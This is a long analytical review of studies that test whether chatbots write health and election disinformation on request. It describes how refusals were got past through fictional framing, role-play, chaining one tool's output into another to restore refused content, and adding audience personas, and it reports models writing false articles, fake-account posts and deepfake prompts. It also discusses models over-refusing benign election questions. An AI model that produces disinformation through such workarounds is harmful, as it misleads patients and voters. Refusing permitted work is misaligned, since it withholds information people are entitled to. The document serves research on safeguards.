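In total, 88 of the 100 answers were false. This figure is not comparable with the 44% from November 2025, because different people are at risk. Someone who requests a false article knows what they asked for, and the article can't mislead anyone else until they publish it. But a user who asks an instructed chatbot about vaccines may believe the answer and act on it the same day.

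The model also has to make a different choice, between following the operator and answering the user honestly. Operators have many legitimate reasons to shape what a chatbot says, so developers train models to follow most of their instructions. A model could be good at recognising a user's request for propaganda and still follow an operator's instruction to give false answers. Claude may be an example, since it produced no disinformation for users in 2023 or 2025 but gave 8 false answers under operator instructions, though these were different versions of Claude.

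The 88% also doesn't measure how often chatbots make errors in everyday use. Ashley Hopkins, the senior author, stressed in Cyprus Mail's *It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information* (2025) that the results don't reflect how the models normally behave. Tests without hostile instructions support this. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 consistently rejected eleven vaccine myths under default settings, even when the user posed as a convinced believer. Rejecting a false claim when asked about it evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse to argue for it.

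An operator doesn't need programming skills to set up a misleading chatbot. The researchers made a prototype in OpenAI's GPT Store, where the public can create and share customised versions of ChatGPT. According to the University of South Australia (2025), where Modi works, they also found tools in the store already giving out health disinformation. RT Magazine's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail to Stop Health Disinformation* reported a disinformation rate of 97% for these tools. That figure alone doesn't show that their makers meant to deceive, because someone who believes in a miracle diet could build the same thing.

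Most of the companies again did not comment. Anthropic told reporters that it trains Claude to be cautious about medical claims and to decline requests for misinformation. Google had no immediate comment, and Meta, xAI and OpenAI did not respond.

### DeepSeek and repeated attempts

*Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a user keeps trying to get health falsehoods from a chatbot. DeepSeek is a Chinese developer of open-weight models, which more than 820 hospitals in China had adopted by May 2025. Between 27 February and 12 March 2025, the researchers tested DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 (a version trained to reason at length before answering) and five OpenAI models, which they accessed through ChatGPT or Copilot.

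Each model received 50 requests for a statement supporting a medical claim. If it declined the direct request, the researchers tried a fictional purpose, then a role, then the same role in a new conversation, stopping as soon as the model complied. The table gives the results, with the last row calculated from the overall totals.

| Model | Complied with the direct request | Complied after reframing | Never complied |
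|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, of 50 | 14 | 36 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, of 50 | 12 | 37 | 1 |
| GPT-4o with reasoning (Copilot), of 50 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
| The other four OpenAI models together, of 200 | 81 | 85 | 34 |

The DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, eventually complied with 100% and 98% of the requests. When asked directly, they wrote the text less often than the Copilot model did, and less often than the other four did on average, so a test that used only direct requests would have made DeepSeek's safeguards look better. But when the researchers said the text was for fiction, V3 complied with all 36 requests it had just declined and R1 with 37 of 38, while the Copilot model complied with 15 of 31.

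These rates are higher than those from November 2025 partly because Yang and colleagues recorded a failure if any of up to four attempts succeeded, whereas Modi and colleagues scored every request separately. The cumulative count is closer to what a determined user would experience, but it will nearly always give a model a higher failure rate.

The claims were also less clearly false. The researchers used 14, one for each medical specialty, and repeated each three or five times to reach 50. Some were plainly wrong, such as that smoking is good for health. Others had no settled answer, such as whether coffee is bad for the heart, and arguing one side of an open question doesn't necessarily produce a falsehood. The direct request also included instructions to be scientifically accurate and to check that references were genuine, so it could reasonably be read as a request for the best honest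 case.

The references are the strongest evidence that the output was still often false. Yang and colleagues checked the 600 references the models supplied and found that 336 (56%) were to publications that don't exist. Another 51 (8.5%) were to real publications that didn't support the claim. DeepSeek-V3 invented 73 of its 100 references, compared with 27 of 70 for the Copilot model.

Yang and colleagues worry about DeepSeek's use in hospitals. Their safeguard test is only indirectly relevant, because a doctor who wants a summary of a patient's record has no reason to ask for disinformation. The invented references are more troubling in a hospital, since a doctor might rely on one without asking for anything false.

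They also report that OpenAI's models had more effective safeguards through Copilot than through ChatGPT, and suggest that Microsoft had added its own protections. Menz and colleagues had found the same in September 2023. But ChatGPT was stricter than Copilot in December 2023, and much stricter in November 2025. The methods and model versions differed each time, so the reversal may be less clear than it looks, but a hospital or school that chose between them based on one test could easily have chosen wrongly.

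### Familiar claims and small samples

The six claims in the November 2025 test are among the best-known health myths on the internet, and the same research group had used them before. Developers could have trained their models to refuse them, even using the exact requests, which Menz and colleagues published with their 2024 paper. ChatGPT's and Claude's perfect scores are therefore weaker evidence of how they would respond to requests about a new rumour during an outbreak, for which no one has prepared examples.

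Models did much worse with obscure falsehoods in *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025). Its 50 requests treated a drug's brand name and generic name as two different medicines and asked for text based on the supposed difference. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied every time, and the smaller of two Llama 3 models complied 47 times. The larger one did best, declining only 21 requests. Earlier work by the same group showed that these models could match the names almost perfectly, so they knew enough to spot the mistake. These are older models, and the requests gave no hint that the user wanted to deceive anyone. The result suggests that models that refuse to write famous myths may still write falsehoods that few people have heard of.

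The samples are also small. With 30 direct requests, Copilot's 47% is compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 64%, and Grok's 63% with one of about 46% to 78%, so the data can't establish which is worse on direct requests. The uncertainty is probably even greater, because the 30 requests cover only six claims and a model that refuses one request about vaccines is likely to refuse the next. Gemini's jump from 0 to 30 when the wording changed is far too large to be chance, but its overall lead of four failures over Grok could be chance.

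One of the two people who coded the replies for Modi and colleagues had also submitted the requests, so could have known which platform wrote each reply. Yang and colleagues guarded against this by removing the models' names and formatting before physicians judged the text. All the requests in these studies were in English, including those Yang and colleagues sent to the Chinese models.

Newer models have replaced most of the models in the tables, often before the results came out. Modi and colleagues submitted their paper on 18 December 2025, less than three weeks after they finished testing, but it did not come out until 20 April 2026. The DeepSeek results took twenty months to come out.

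## How often do they write election and political falsehoods?

In 2024, most language models would write false election stories on request. Williams and colleagues found this by sending a set of requests called DisElect to 13 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3 (April 2024). Only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro explicitly refused more than 10% of the requests on any subject. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 did not exceed that rate, and the researchers did not test Claude. Developers have since replaced all 13 models, so these rates don't describe current ones. DisElect is still useful because it shows which political requests the models refused, which more recent tests seldom examine.

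### A false campaign in four stages

Half of DisElect's 2,200 malicious requests are for false information about voting, and the other half are for fictitious claims about British members of parliament (MPs). The voting claims were that the date of the vote had changed, that people could use any polling station in the country, and that a library card or a fingerprint was valid voter ID. The claims about MPs were that they had been accused of misusing campaign funds, were being investigated for colluding with China, had been arrested for drug possession, or had approved a nuclear power station in their constituency. Williams and colleagues generated the requests by combining these claims with the names of 50 towns and 50 MPs.

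The requests cover four stages of an influence operation. The model writes the start of a news article that makes the claim, a profile for a fake social media account, a post in which the account holder complains about the news, and a reply that agrees with the post. The posts and replies make it look as though the public is already discussing the story. Every request except the one for the article specifies a left-wing or right-wing author.

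Averaged across the 13 models, the refusal rate was 12.4% for requests about MPs and 6.8% for requests about voting, but three models made most of the refusals. If the other ten had refused nothing, those three would have refused about 54% of the requests about MPs and 29% of those about voting. Their actual rates were probably a little lower, because Phi-2, one of the other ten, also refused a few requests. Anyone planning a disinformation campaign could have picked one of the models that complied.

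Soft refusals, by contrast, were less common for MPs (17.5%) than for voting (21.4%). Williams and colleagues suggest that developers had done more safety fine-tuning on political figures. The claims about drugs and China drew more refusals than the one about the power station, so defamation may also be a factor, as it was with the Llama Guard filters.

### Requests that look harmless one at a time

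Many DisElect requests look harmless when read one at a time. The dataset's design implies that 200 of the 2,200 malicious requests ask only for a profile of a left-wing or right-wing resident of some town and contain no false claim. An article about an MP who supports a new power station could easily be true. Even when a claim is false, such as one about a changed polling date, the model may be unable to detect this because the change could have happened after its training ended.

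Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that models should refuse every request in the set. The compliance rates therefore show how useful the models would be to an influence operation, not how often their safety training failed.

The harm comes from combining many pieces of text. If a company sees one account ask for hundreds of complaints about the same MP, half written as if by left-wing voters and half as if by right-wing ones, it has evidence of deception that no single request provides. Williams and colleagues therefore doubt that developers can solve the problem within the model alone. They suggest looking for patterns of misuse across many requests, and note that AI companies and social media platforms already do some of this. Such monitoring would not work for open-weight models running on private machines.

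The test may also overstate how well the refusals would hold up. Williams and colleagues used one wording for each type of request and did not try to get around refusals, though a real operator probably would.

### Refusing ordinary questions about elections

DisElect also contains 50 good-faith questions about elections to test for over-refusal. A model that has learned to refuse election requests in general, rather than deceptive ones, will also refuse to tell someone how to register to vote.

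Llama 2 and Gemma refused some of the benign questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral each refused one benign question and none of the malicious requests. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused malicious requests but no benign questions, so a model could refuse malicious requests without over-refusing. Llama 3 also refused no benign questions, though it refused far fewer malicious requests than Llama 2 had nine months earlier. Williams and colleagues therefore generalize too broadly when they write in their summary that the models that refused malicious requests also refused benign ones.

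The benign set is a limited control because it consists of questions, while the malicious requests are writing tasks. A model that answered questions but refused to write any post about an MP, true or false, would get a perfect score. A fairer control would be the same writing task with a true claim. Williams and colleagues cite an earlier study that tested GPT-3 this way, using tweets on subjects such as climate change and vaccine safety. GPT-3 fulfilled 99 of 101 requests for accurate tweets and 80 of 102 for false ones. Anthropic did something similar with its paired election prompts.

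Platform filters can over-refuse too. Before three German state elections in September 2024, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch found that Google's Gemini chatbot was extremely effective at blocking election-related queries in the browser. When the researchers used Gemini's API, it answered, but between 45% and 60% of its answers were inaccurate. The browser block therefore kept both correct information and many errors from voters. Finding both the block and the inaccurate answers required testing the browser and the API.

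### Right-wing authors, Labour MPs and women

Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro were all much more likely to refuse requests that specified a right-wing author, whether the claims were about voting or about MPs. Their refusal patterns otherwise had little in common. For the voting requests, the stages one model refused most often did not predict which stages another would refuse.

In a separate experiment, Williams and colleagues tested whether refusals depended on the author's politics. They asked each model for text about the same MP, accused of misusing campaign funds, from both a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. Llama 2 and Gemma refused some of the right-wing versions but none of the left-wing ones. The MP and the accusation were the same, so the difference must have come from the political label.

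All three models were also more likely to refuse to write claims about women than about men, and about Labour MPs than about Conservatives or members of other parties. On average, they refused most often for female Labour MPs and least often for male Conservatives. Williams and colleagues ranked the groups of MPs, divided by party and gender, by refusal rate and found nearly the same order across models, with a median rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

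These results are good evidence that the three models treated similar political requests unequally. Someone wanting fake posts from left-wing voters, or a false story about a male Conservative, would have been refused less often. The same unequal treatment could affect honest users, such as a teacher who wants sample arguments from both sides. Williams and colleagues warn that the public could lose trust in models that won't write from some political viewpoints.

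DisElect measures only which requests the models refused, not why they refused some more often than others. The higher refusal rate for right-wing requests therefore doesn't establish that the models held left-wing opinions, or that Meta and Google meant to favour Labour. The examples of disinformation and hate speech used in safety fine-tuning may have included more right-wing than left-wing text, which would make the models refuse right-wing requests more often even if nobody intended it. Training against the harassment of women might similarly explain the difference by gender.

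The result for parties is weaker than the result for authors. It rests on 20 Labour and 20 Conservative MPs, half of them women, so the comparison between female Labour MPs and male Conservatives involves only ten people on each side. They may also differ in ways that affect refusals besides party and gender, such as how often they are the target of online abuse. Williams and colleagues report party and author separately, so it is unclear whether the models were reacting to Labour MPs as such or to right-wing attacks on them. The other ten models refused too little to reveal a partisan pattern, if they had one.

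### Tests before the 2026 midterms

Independent tests before the November 2026 US midterms focused more on images and audio than on articles. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested six popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, described the tests in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

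The researchers first asked the chatbots to help them make convincing content about common election conspiracy theories, and all of them did. They then asked for 100 text prompts that anyone could paste into an image or video generator to produce fake evidence. Most of the chatbots refused, saying they could not help spread disinformation. The exception was Grok, which warned that some of the material could lead to civil unrest but wrote all 100 prompts, noting that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities.

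Norden guesses that Grok was referring to its system prompt, the hidden instructions that its developer, xAI, publishes online. In later runs, Grok no longer gave this reason but still wrote the prompts. If Norden is right, the first runs show that when a developer lists forbidden subjects, a model may treat anything missing from the list as permitted. The other chatbots' refusals are encouraging, but they came only when the researchers asked for bulk production. By then, the chatbots had already given advice on making the fakes convincing.

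Every tool that the Brennan Center used to make images, video or audio produced some convincing fakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a partial refusal that a simple count would miss. When asked to show someone tampering with postal ballots, the video and image generator Runway made the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. The researchers then asked Gemini to put the ballots back, and it did. Runway's substitution, the visual equivalent of a soft refusal, didn't prevent the fake because Gemini, another company's product, had no information about what Runway had refused to show.

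Two versions of the same product could also respond differently. In the first round, a slower version of ChatGPT that reasons before answering would make a fake government memo only if it was labeled as fictional. The faster version removed the label on request. A study that tested only the slower version would have recorded a refusal, even though any user with access to both could get the unlabeled memo.

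When the Brennan Center repeated the image tests in October 2026, the fast version of ChatGPT drew the memo as a cartoon and the slow one refused. OpenAI says it now stylises election images that users request. Other products had become more permissive. Meta AI made a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, though with some garbled text, and Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) concludes that only one of the companies behind the six retested image generators had made real safety improvements.

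### Scripts for false news reports

The closest recent test of political writing comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 19 February 2026) tested the voice assistants ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+, but did not identify the underlying model versions. It used 20 false claims, five each on health, US politics, world news and foreign disinformation.

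NewsGuard tests each claim with three types of prompt. In an "innocent" prompt, it asks the chatbot whether the claim is true. In a "leading" prompt, it treats the claim as true and asks for details. In a "malign" prompt, it asks for false content, in this case a script that narrates the claim as fact, and sometimes adds instructions meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Only the malign prompts test whether a chatbot will write a falsehood on request.

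ChatGPT Voice and Gemini Live complied with 19 of their 40 malign prompts (48%). NewsGuard's article is inconsistent about which complied with nine and which with ten. Alexa+ complied with none. In one case, both ChatGPT and Gemini produced a radio segment claiming that children of Ukrainian oligarchs had died in a fire at a Swiss ski resort, although no Ukrainians were known to be among the victims.

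At least 18 of the 19 failures came from the 30 prompts on politics and news, a failure rate of at least 60%. At most one involved a health claim. ChatGPT declined all five health claims, and when asked for a segment on the supposed dangers of the hepatitis B vaccine, it debunked the claim instead. This large gap may have as much to do with familiarity as with subject, because doubts about vaccines are old and well documented, while several of the political rumours were only weeks old. Five health claims are too few to separate the two effects.

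Amazon told NewsGuard that Alexa+ draws on reporting from the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 local newspapers, and that it has safeguards throughout. NewsGuard takes the result as evidence that access to accurate news can prevent false claims. Good sources would help a chatbot recognise a recent rumour, but Gemini and ChatGPT can search the web too. NewsGuard also did not ask for scripts about true events, so Alexa+ may simply be reluctant to produce any news segments.

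### Repeating a falsehood is a different failure

Many widely quoted figures about chatbots and political falsehoods come from tests in which the user mostly asks questions. The same chatbot can repeat falsehoods at a very different rate when answering questions than when asked to write them. In the audio test, ChatGPT and Gemini repeated the falsehood in response to 8 of 80 innocent and leading prompts (10%), compared with 48% of malign ones. All six chatbots tested by the Brennan Center disputed every election conspiracy theory, even when the researchers posed as sympathisers and kept pressing, but half of the responses still contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. Claude, for example, rightly rejected the idea that someone could rig an election by bribing a single worker, but wrongly stated that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

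NewsGuard's regular audits combine results from its three types of prompt into one score, so the score doesn't separately measure honest mistakes or compliance with propagandists. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compared ten chatbots' responses in August 2024 and August 2025. The share of responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%, while the share that gave no answer fell from 31% to zero. The last three rows of the table follow from those figures.

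| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False claims as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |
| False claims and non-answers together | 49% | 35% |

The chatbots spread more falsehoods in 2025, but they also debunked more. Part of the apparent doubling in falsehoods is due to chatbots answering questions they used to avoid. Among the answers they gave, the false share rose by about a third.

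In a press release, NewsGuard (2025) announced that the average "fail rate" had doubled. A month earlier, NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) had counted non-answers as well as false claims as failures. By that definition, the rate fell from 49% to 35%. Counting non-answers as failures makes sense when the user wants the news, but not for malign prompts, because a chatbot that refused every request for propaganda would fail every time.

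NewsGuard attributes the fall in non-answers mainly to web search. In 2024 a chatbot might say that its training data ended before the event in question, or decline to discuss a sensitive subject. By 2025 it could look the event up, and sometimes found a propaganda site. A statement about missing data has nothing to do with safety fine-tuning, and NewsGuard's figures don't show how many of the 31% were refusals on safety grounds. The fall therefore doesn't show that chatbots had become less willing to refuse harmful requests.

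Comparing two months is also risky because the claims change each time. In July 2025, 11 chatbots repeated falsehoods 20% of the time, hardly more than a year earlier. The rate then rose by 15 points in a month. In January 2026 it was a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), which used ten claims. Differences between products may be more informative, since all of them are tested on the same claims in a given month. In August 2025 the rate was 10% for Claude and about 17% for Gemini, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Perplexity repeated almost half of the claims, though a year earlier it had debunked every claim it was given.

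### The dispute over Russian propaganda

NewsGuard partly blames hostile governments for the false answers. In March 2025 it reported that chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of responses. It argued that the network was "grooming" language models by flooding the internet with falsehoods that would end up in their training data or search results.

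In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) dispute both the figure and the explanation. They object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts or its coding rules, relied on obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and counted some responses as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation.

On 22 April 2025, the researchers ran their own test on ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. They entered each of 13 English prompts into each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 responses. Only 21 of these (5%) supported the disinformation. Gemini did so most often, in 13.5% of its responses. The chatbots cited the Pravda network in 34 responses (8%), but only four of those used the links to support a false claim.

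All 34 citations came from prompts about narrow or obscure claims, including some of NewsGuard's. None came from the three prompts about well-known claims that reputable outlets had debunked. Alyukov and colleagues infer that the cause is usually a "data void", a subject on which a search finds little except unreliable sources. They argue that if Russia had successfully groomed the models, the citations should have appeared across all kinds of prompts.

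Their objections to the 33% figure are convincing, but 5% is not a general rate either. It comes from a single day of testing with 13 prompts, more than half of which they wrote or chose themselves. The study, which they describe as preliminary, also predates the August 2025 audit, so it doesn't contradict the reported fall in non-answers. It does weaken NewsGuard's suggestion that chatbots give false answers because propagandists have targeted them.

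The two explanations can both be true, since a propagandist can fill a data void on purpose. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial. NewsGuard (2025) said the failure rate in its June 2025 audit was high because reliable information had been scarce or slow to appear, which is close to describing a data void.

More recent evidence on how chatbots answer questions is mixed. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with two NewsGuard researchers on 30 questions about false narratives from China, Iran and Russia. The narratives first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR found that the chatbots did surprisingly well, but that some of the AI summaries at the top of search results warranted more caution.

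Two months later, on 20 October 2026, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate nominee in Texas, of misconduct. Early voting had begun the day before. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, the video was linked to Russia, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. Norden had been somewhat reassured that election conspiracy theories tend to repeat the same themes, because chatbots have plenty of material to rebut them. But chatbots have no such material for a new accusation against one person until journalists have had time to check it.

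## Does naming a target audience lower the refusal rate?

In tests of models from 2024 and earlier, chatbots wrote falsehoods slightly more readily when the user named a target audience. Zugecova and colleagues found this with six models in English, and Leite and colleagues found it with eight models in four languages. The effect was large in only a few models and close to zero in others, so both groups overstate the result when they conclude that personalisation can work as a jailbreak. It is also unclear whether the audience caused the effect or something else in the longer request did.

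There are good reasons to expect that naming a target audience would raise the refusal rate. Someone who asks for an article claiming that COVID-19 vaccines kill people might be a teacher preparing a lesson, but a request for a version that plays on parents' fears looks much more like an attempt to manipulate somebody. OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits models from writing political manipulation aimed at a demographic group, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) quotes an OpenAI policy against campaign materials "personalized to or targeted at specific demographics". A model that followed these rules would refuse more often when the user named an audience, at least for political claims.

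### Six models and seven audiences

In the second half of 2024, Zugecova and colleagues asked six models for news articles supporting six of the false narratives that Vykopal and colleagues had used. They classed three as health claims: that people die after COVID-19 vaccination, that cannabis kills cancer, and that planes spray "chemtrails". The other three were political: that the EU is hiding insects in food, that Ukraine hosts secret American bio-labs, and that the massacre of civilians in Bucha was staged.

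Each request came in three versions. The first named no audience, and the second named one of seven (European conservatives, European liberals, rural residents, urban residents, students, parents or seniors). The third also included a description of the group, from about 80 words for parents to about 200 for rural residents. The description of seniors included chronic illness, isolation and a tendency to respond well to nostalgic messages. The six models replied three times to every combination, producing 2,268 texts.

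Gemma-2-27B refused 66% of its requests, according to the LLM judge. Falcon 40B refused 7%, Llama 3.1 70B 5%, and GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and Mistral Nemo 1% each. Vicuna 33B refused almost nothing. Few models wrote a rebuttal instead of refusing, and only 20 of the texts that weren't refusals disagreed with the falsehood.

### The published percentages are too small

Zugecova and colleagues report that safety filters activated in 5.2% of cases with no target audience, 4.5% with a named audience and 3.5% with a described one. These can't be the refusal rates for each type of request. With 756 requests of each type, they would average 4.4%, or about 100 refusals in total, but Gemma alone refused about 250 times.

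The figures make sense as shares of all 2,268 texts, since they add up to 13.2%, almost exactly the average of the six models' refusal rates. The refusal rate for each type of request is its number of refusals divided by 756 instead of 2,268.

| | No audience | Audience named | Audience named and described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 5.2% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| Refusals, as a share of 2,268 texts | 118 | 102 | 79 |
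| Refusal rate among 756 requests | 15.6% | 13.5% | 10.5% |

Describing an audience was therefore associated with a drop of about 5 percentage points in the refusal rate, or a third of all refusals. The published figures suggest a drop of only 1.7 points, which Leite and colleagues cite when they present their own 4-point effect as an extension of the earlier work. After the correction, the two effects are about the same size, although one study counts only refusals and the other also counts disclaimers.

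Most of the fall in the refusal rate comes from Gemma. It refused 152 of the 252 requests that named an audience, or 60%. (The paper gives this as 152 out of 378, but that total includes the 126 requests that named no audience, which the paper's chart leaves out.) Since Gemma refused 66% of all 378 requests, it must have refused about 97 of the 126 that named no audience, or 77%.

The two versions that named a target audience averaged about 27 fewer refusals per 756 requests than the version that didn't. Gemma accounted for about 21 of those 27. The combined refusal rate of the other five models fell from roughly 3.3% to 2.3%.

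Falcon may have refused slightly more often when the request named an audience. It refused 19 of those 252 requests (7.5%), and its overall rate implies that it refused 6 to 9 of the 126 requests that didn't name one (5% to 7%). Zugecova and colleagues write that naming an audience lowered the refusal rate for each model individually, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Vicuna almost never refused, so its rate had little room to fall.

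So the English evidence that naming an audience works as a jailbreak comes mainly from one model, and that model still refused most of the requests that named an audience. The evidence also covers only six claims. The request without an audience was presumably the same whichever group it was paired with, so each model's 126 baseline replies would come from six different requests, each repeated 21 times.

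A smaller experiment suggests that the choice of audience may matter too. It used descriptions of five individual readers instead of broad groups, and paired three of them with the same chemtrails story. Of these three, the models refused least often for an urban mother interested in natural parenting and most often for a student interested in exercise and healthy living. Because the comparison rests on a single claim, the difference may not carry over to other subjects.

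### A much larger test

Leite and colleagues started from 432 requests based on 324 false narratives from fact-checkers' collections, which cover politics, celebrity gossip and COVID-19. They sent each request without naming an audience in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi, then again with each of 150 personas. Each persona combined one of six countries, one of five generations and one of five political positions from far left to far right.

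Each prompt was run three times, which produced 5,184 texts per model with no target audience named and 194,400 with one. The models dated from December 2024 or earlier. The table shows clean compliance as a share of well-formed replies, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Clean compliance, no audience | Clean compliance, with an audience | Relative change in refusals and disclaimers |
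|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 98.0% | 98.8% | −39% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 89.6% | 93.7% | −40% |
| Mistral Nemo | 87.6% | 96.0% | −68% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.6% | 93.8% | −54% |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 87.7% | −24% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.1% | 74.7% | +6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.5% | 63.6% | −22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.4% | 53.3% | −2% |
| All models | 78.2% | 82.2% | −18% |

Gemma had the largest rise in clean compliance, at 10 points. A larger Gemma model behaved similarly in the earlier study. Mistral had the largest proportional drop in refusals and warnings, from about 12% of replies when no audience was named to 4% when one was. Grok rarely refused or warned even without a named audience, so its rate could hardly fall. Claude hardly changed and Llama became slightly stricter, though differences of about a point could be noise.

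Naming an audience made much less difference than switching from Claude to GPT-4o. Adding a persona raised the compliance rate by an average of 4 percentage points, while GPT-4o's rate was more than 30 points higher than Claude's with or without a persona.

Claude's 52% is hard to compare with its perfect scores in the health tests described earlier, because those tests used other versions of Claude and a few famous medical myths, whereas many of the falsehoods here were gossip or minor political stories. A developer might not want its model to refuse all of them, so the rates show the effect of naming an audience better than they show how safe each model was.

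Qwen's clean compliance on requests that name an audience falls from 94% to 70% if malformed replies are also counted as failures. Leite and colleagues chart the malformed share only for these requests. If these longer requests produced more malformed replies than those without an audience, the number of usable articles may have risen by less than the increase in the table, or not at all for some models.

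### Languages, topics and names

Naming a target audience had the largest effect in English, where clean compliance rose from 75.6% to 83.5%. It rose from 76.5% to 80.4% in Russian and from 80.7% to 84.0% in Portuguese, but barely changed in Hindi (80.3% to 80.4%). Models refused or warned most often in English when no audience was named, but naming one raised clean compliance in English almost to the Portuguese rate.

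Some of this difference may come from how the researchers sorted the replies. Automatic rules removed text in the wrong language before an LLM judge looked for refusals. Models mostly refused in English whatever the language of the request, so the rules could have discarded an English refusal of a Hindi request as malformed. This wouldn't affect the English results, but it could hide refusals in the other three languages and make the measured effect of naming an audience in those languages too high or too low.

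Among requests that named a target audience, Russian accounted for the most refusals in every model except Mistral. All of Grok's refusals were in Russian, but Grok refused only about 0.1% of requests. The dataset had twice as many texts in Russian as in Portuguese or Hindi, which would inflate Russian's share of refusals. It had equal numbers in Russian and English, so comparing those two languages is fairer.

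Models refused most often when the falsehood concerned religion, health and safety, or crime, and complied most often when it concerned justice or the economy. Leite and colleagues suggest this is because the economic and legal stories were less emotionally charged. The result also fits the gap in Meta's Llama Guard filters, which have no category for false claims about employment figures. Disclaimers varied much less by topic than refusals did.

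The results for named people are less reliable than they look, because several names have identical refusal rates. Models refused 54.80% of the requests that mentioned Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine, which Leite and colleagues take as a sign that politically charged names trigger safeguards. The figures for Adolf Hitler and for Nazism are also 54.80%. Bernie Sanders, the writer Caitlin Johnstone and "Barry Soetoro", a name that conspiracy theorists use for Barack Obama, all have a figure of 46.55%.

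The most likely explanation is that each group of names comes from a single story. A model that refused to link Zelensky to Nazism may have been reacting to the accusation, and might have refused to make it about anyone. The same problem affects the disclaimer rates, which are identical for the television station WKRG and the journalist Marty Baron. To measure the effect of a name, researchers would need to keep the accusation the same and change the person, as Williams and colleagues did with British MPs.

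Leite and colleagues don't break refusals down by the audience's generation or politics. A fifth of the personas belonged to Generation Alpha, which the researchers define as children aged 12 or under, so a breakdown by generation would show whether models were more reluctant to write propaganda for children, as one would hope. A breakdown by politics would show whether models that refused right-wing authors more often, as some did in Williams and colleagues' study, also refused more often when the intended readers were right-wing.

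### Whether the text was really tailored

A model can accept a request for tailored propaganda and then write a generic article. Leite and colleagues used another LLM judge to check whether each text reflected the reader's country, generation and politics. Grok's texts reflected 91% of these attributes, GPT-4o's 85% and Claude's 72%, while Vicuna's reflected 41%. Models adapted their texts to the reader's country most often. Claude did so in 88% of its texts, but adapted only 52% to the reader's generation.

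These scores are rough because the judge matched human labels only moderately well, with a macro-F1 of 0.68, and the human coders often disagreed with each other. When labeling the reader's generation in Hindi texts, the coders agreed slightly less often than chance would predict.

Whether a reply is generic matters when researchers compare a model's behavior with its developer's rules. *Comparison requires valid measurement* points out that campaign material might not break OpenAI's policy if it is too generic to count as tailored. By that standard, some replies counted as clean compliance with a persona-targeted request would not violate the policy, even though they spread the same falsehood.

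When models did tailor the text, they made its style more manipulative. An automatic classifier found an average of 4.3 different persuasion techniques in the tailored texts and 3.0 in those written without a target audience. In English, articles for baby boomers used more language about memory, and those for Generation Z used more internet slang. These results don't show whether such changes persuade readers.

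The models in the earlier study could tailor text too, at least when they were given a description of the audience. KInIT, the Slovak institute where most of that study's researchers work, reports in *Výskumná správa o potenciáli veľkých jazykových modelov generovať personalizovaný text* (2025) that nearly two-thirds of the texts with a described audience received the top score for personalisation.

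### Does the audience cause the difference?

Neither study isolates the effect of naming an audience. Leite and colleagues added instructions to every persona-targeted request, telling the model to be specific, mention nationalities and use regional and social references. The requests without an audience did not include these instructions. The extra text might itself lower refusals by making the false claim a smaller part of the request, or by making the task resemble ordinary marketing work.

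Zugecova and colleagues say in their summary that personalisation reduces safety-filter activations, but their limitations section names the length of the request as a possible cause. Their middle version, which gave only the group's name and should have added much less text, produced 102 refusals compared with 118. A difference that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, even if all the replies were independent. The fall to 79 is much less likely to be chance, but those requests were up to 200 words longer.

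Length can't explain everything either, because Llama received the same extra instructions as the other models and complied slightly less often. It may have reacted to the demographic labels as one would expect from OpenAI's rules, while other models did not.

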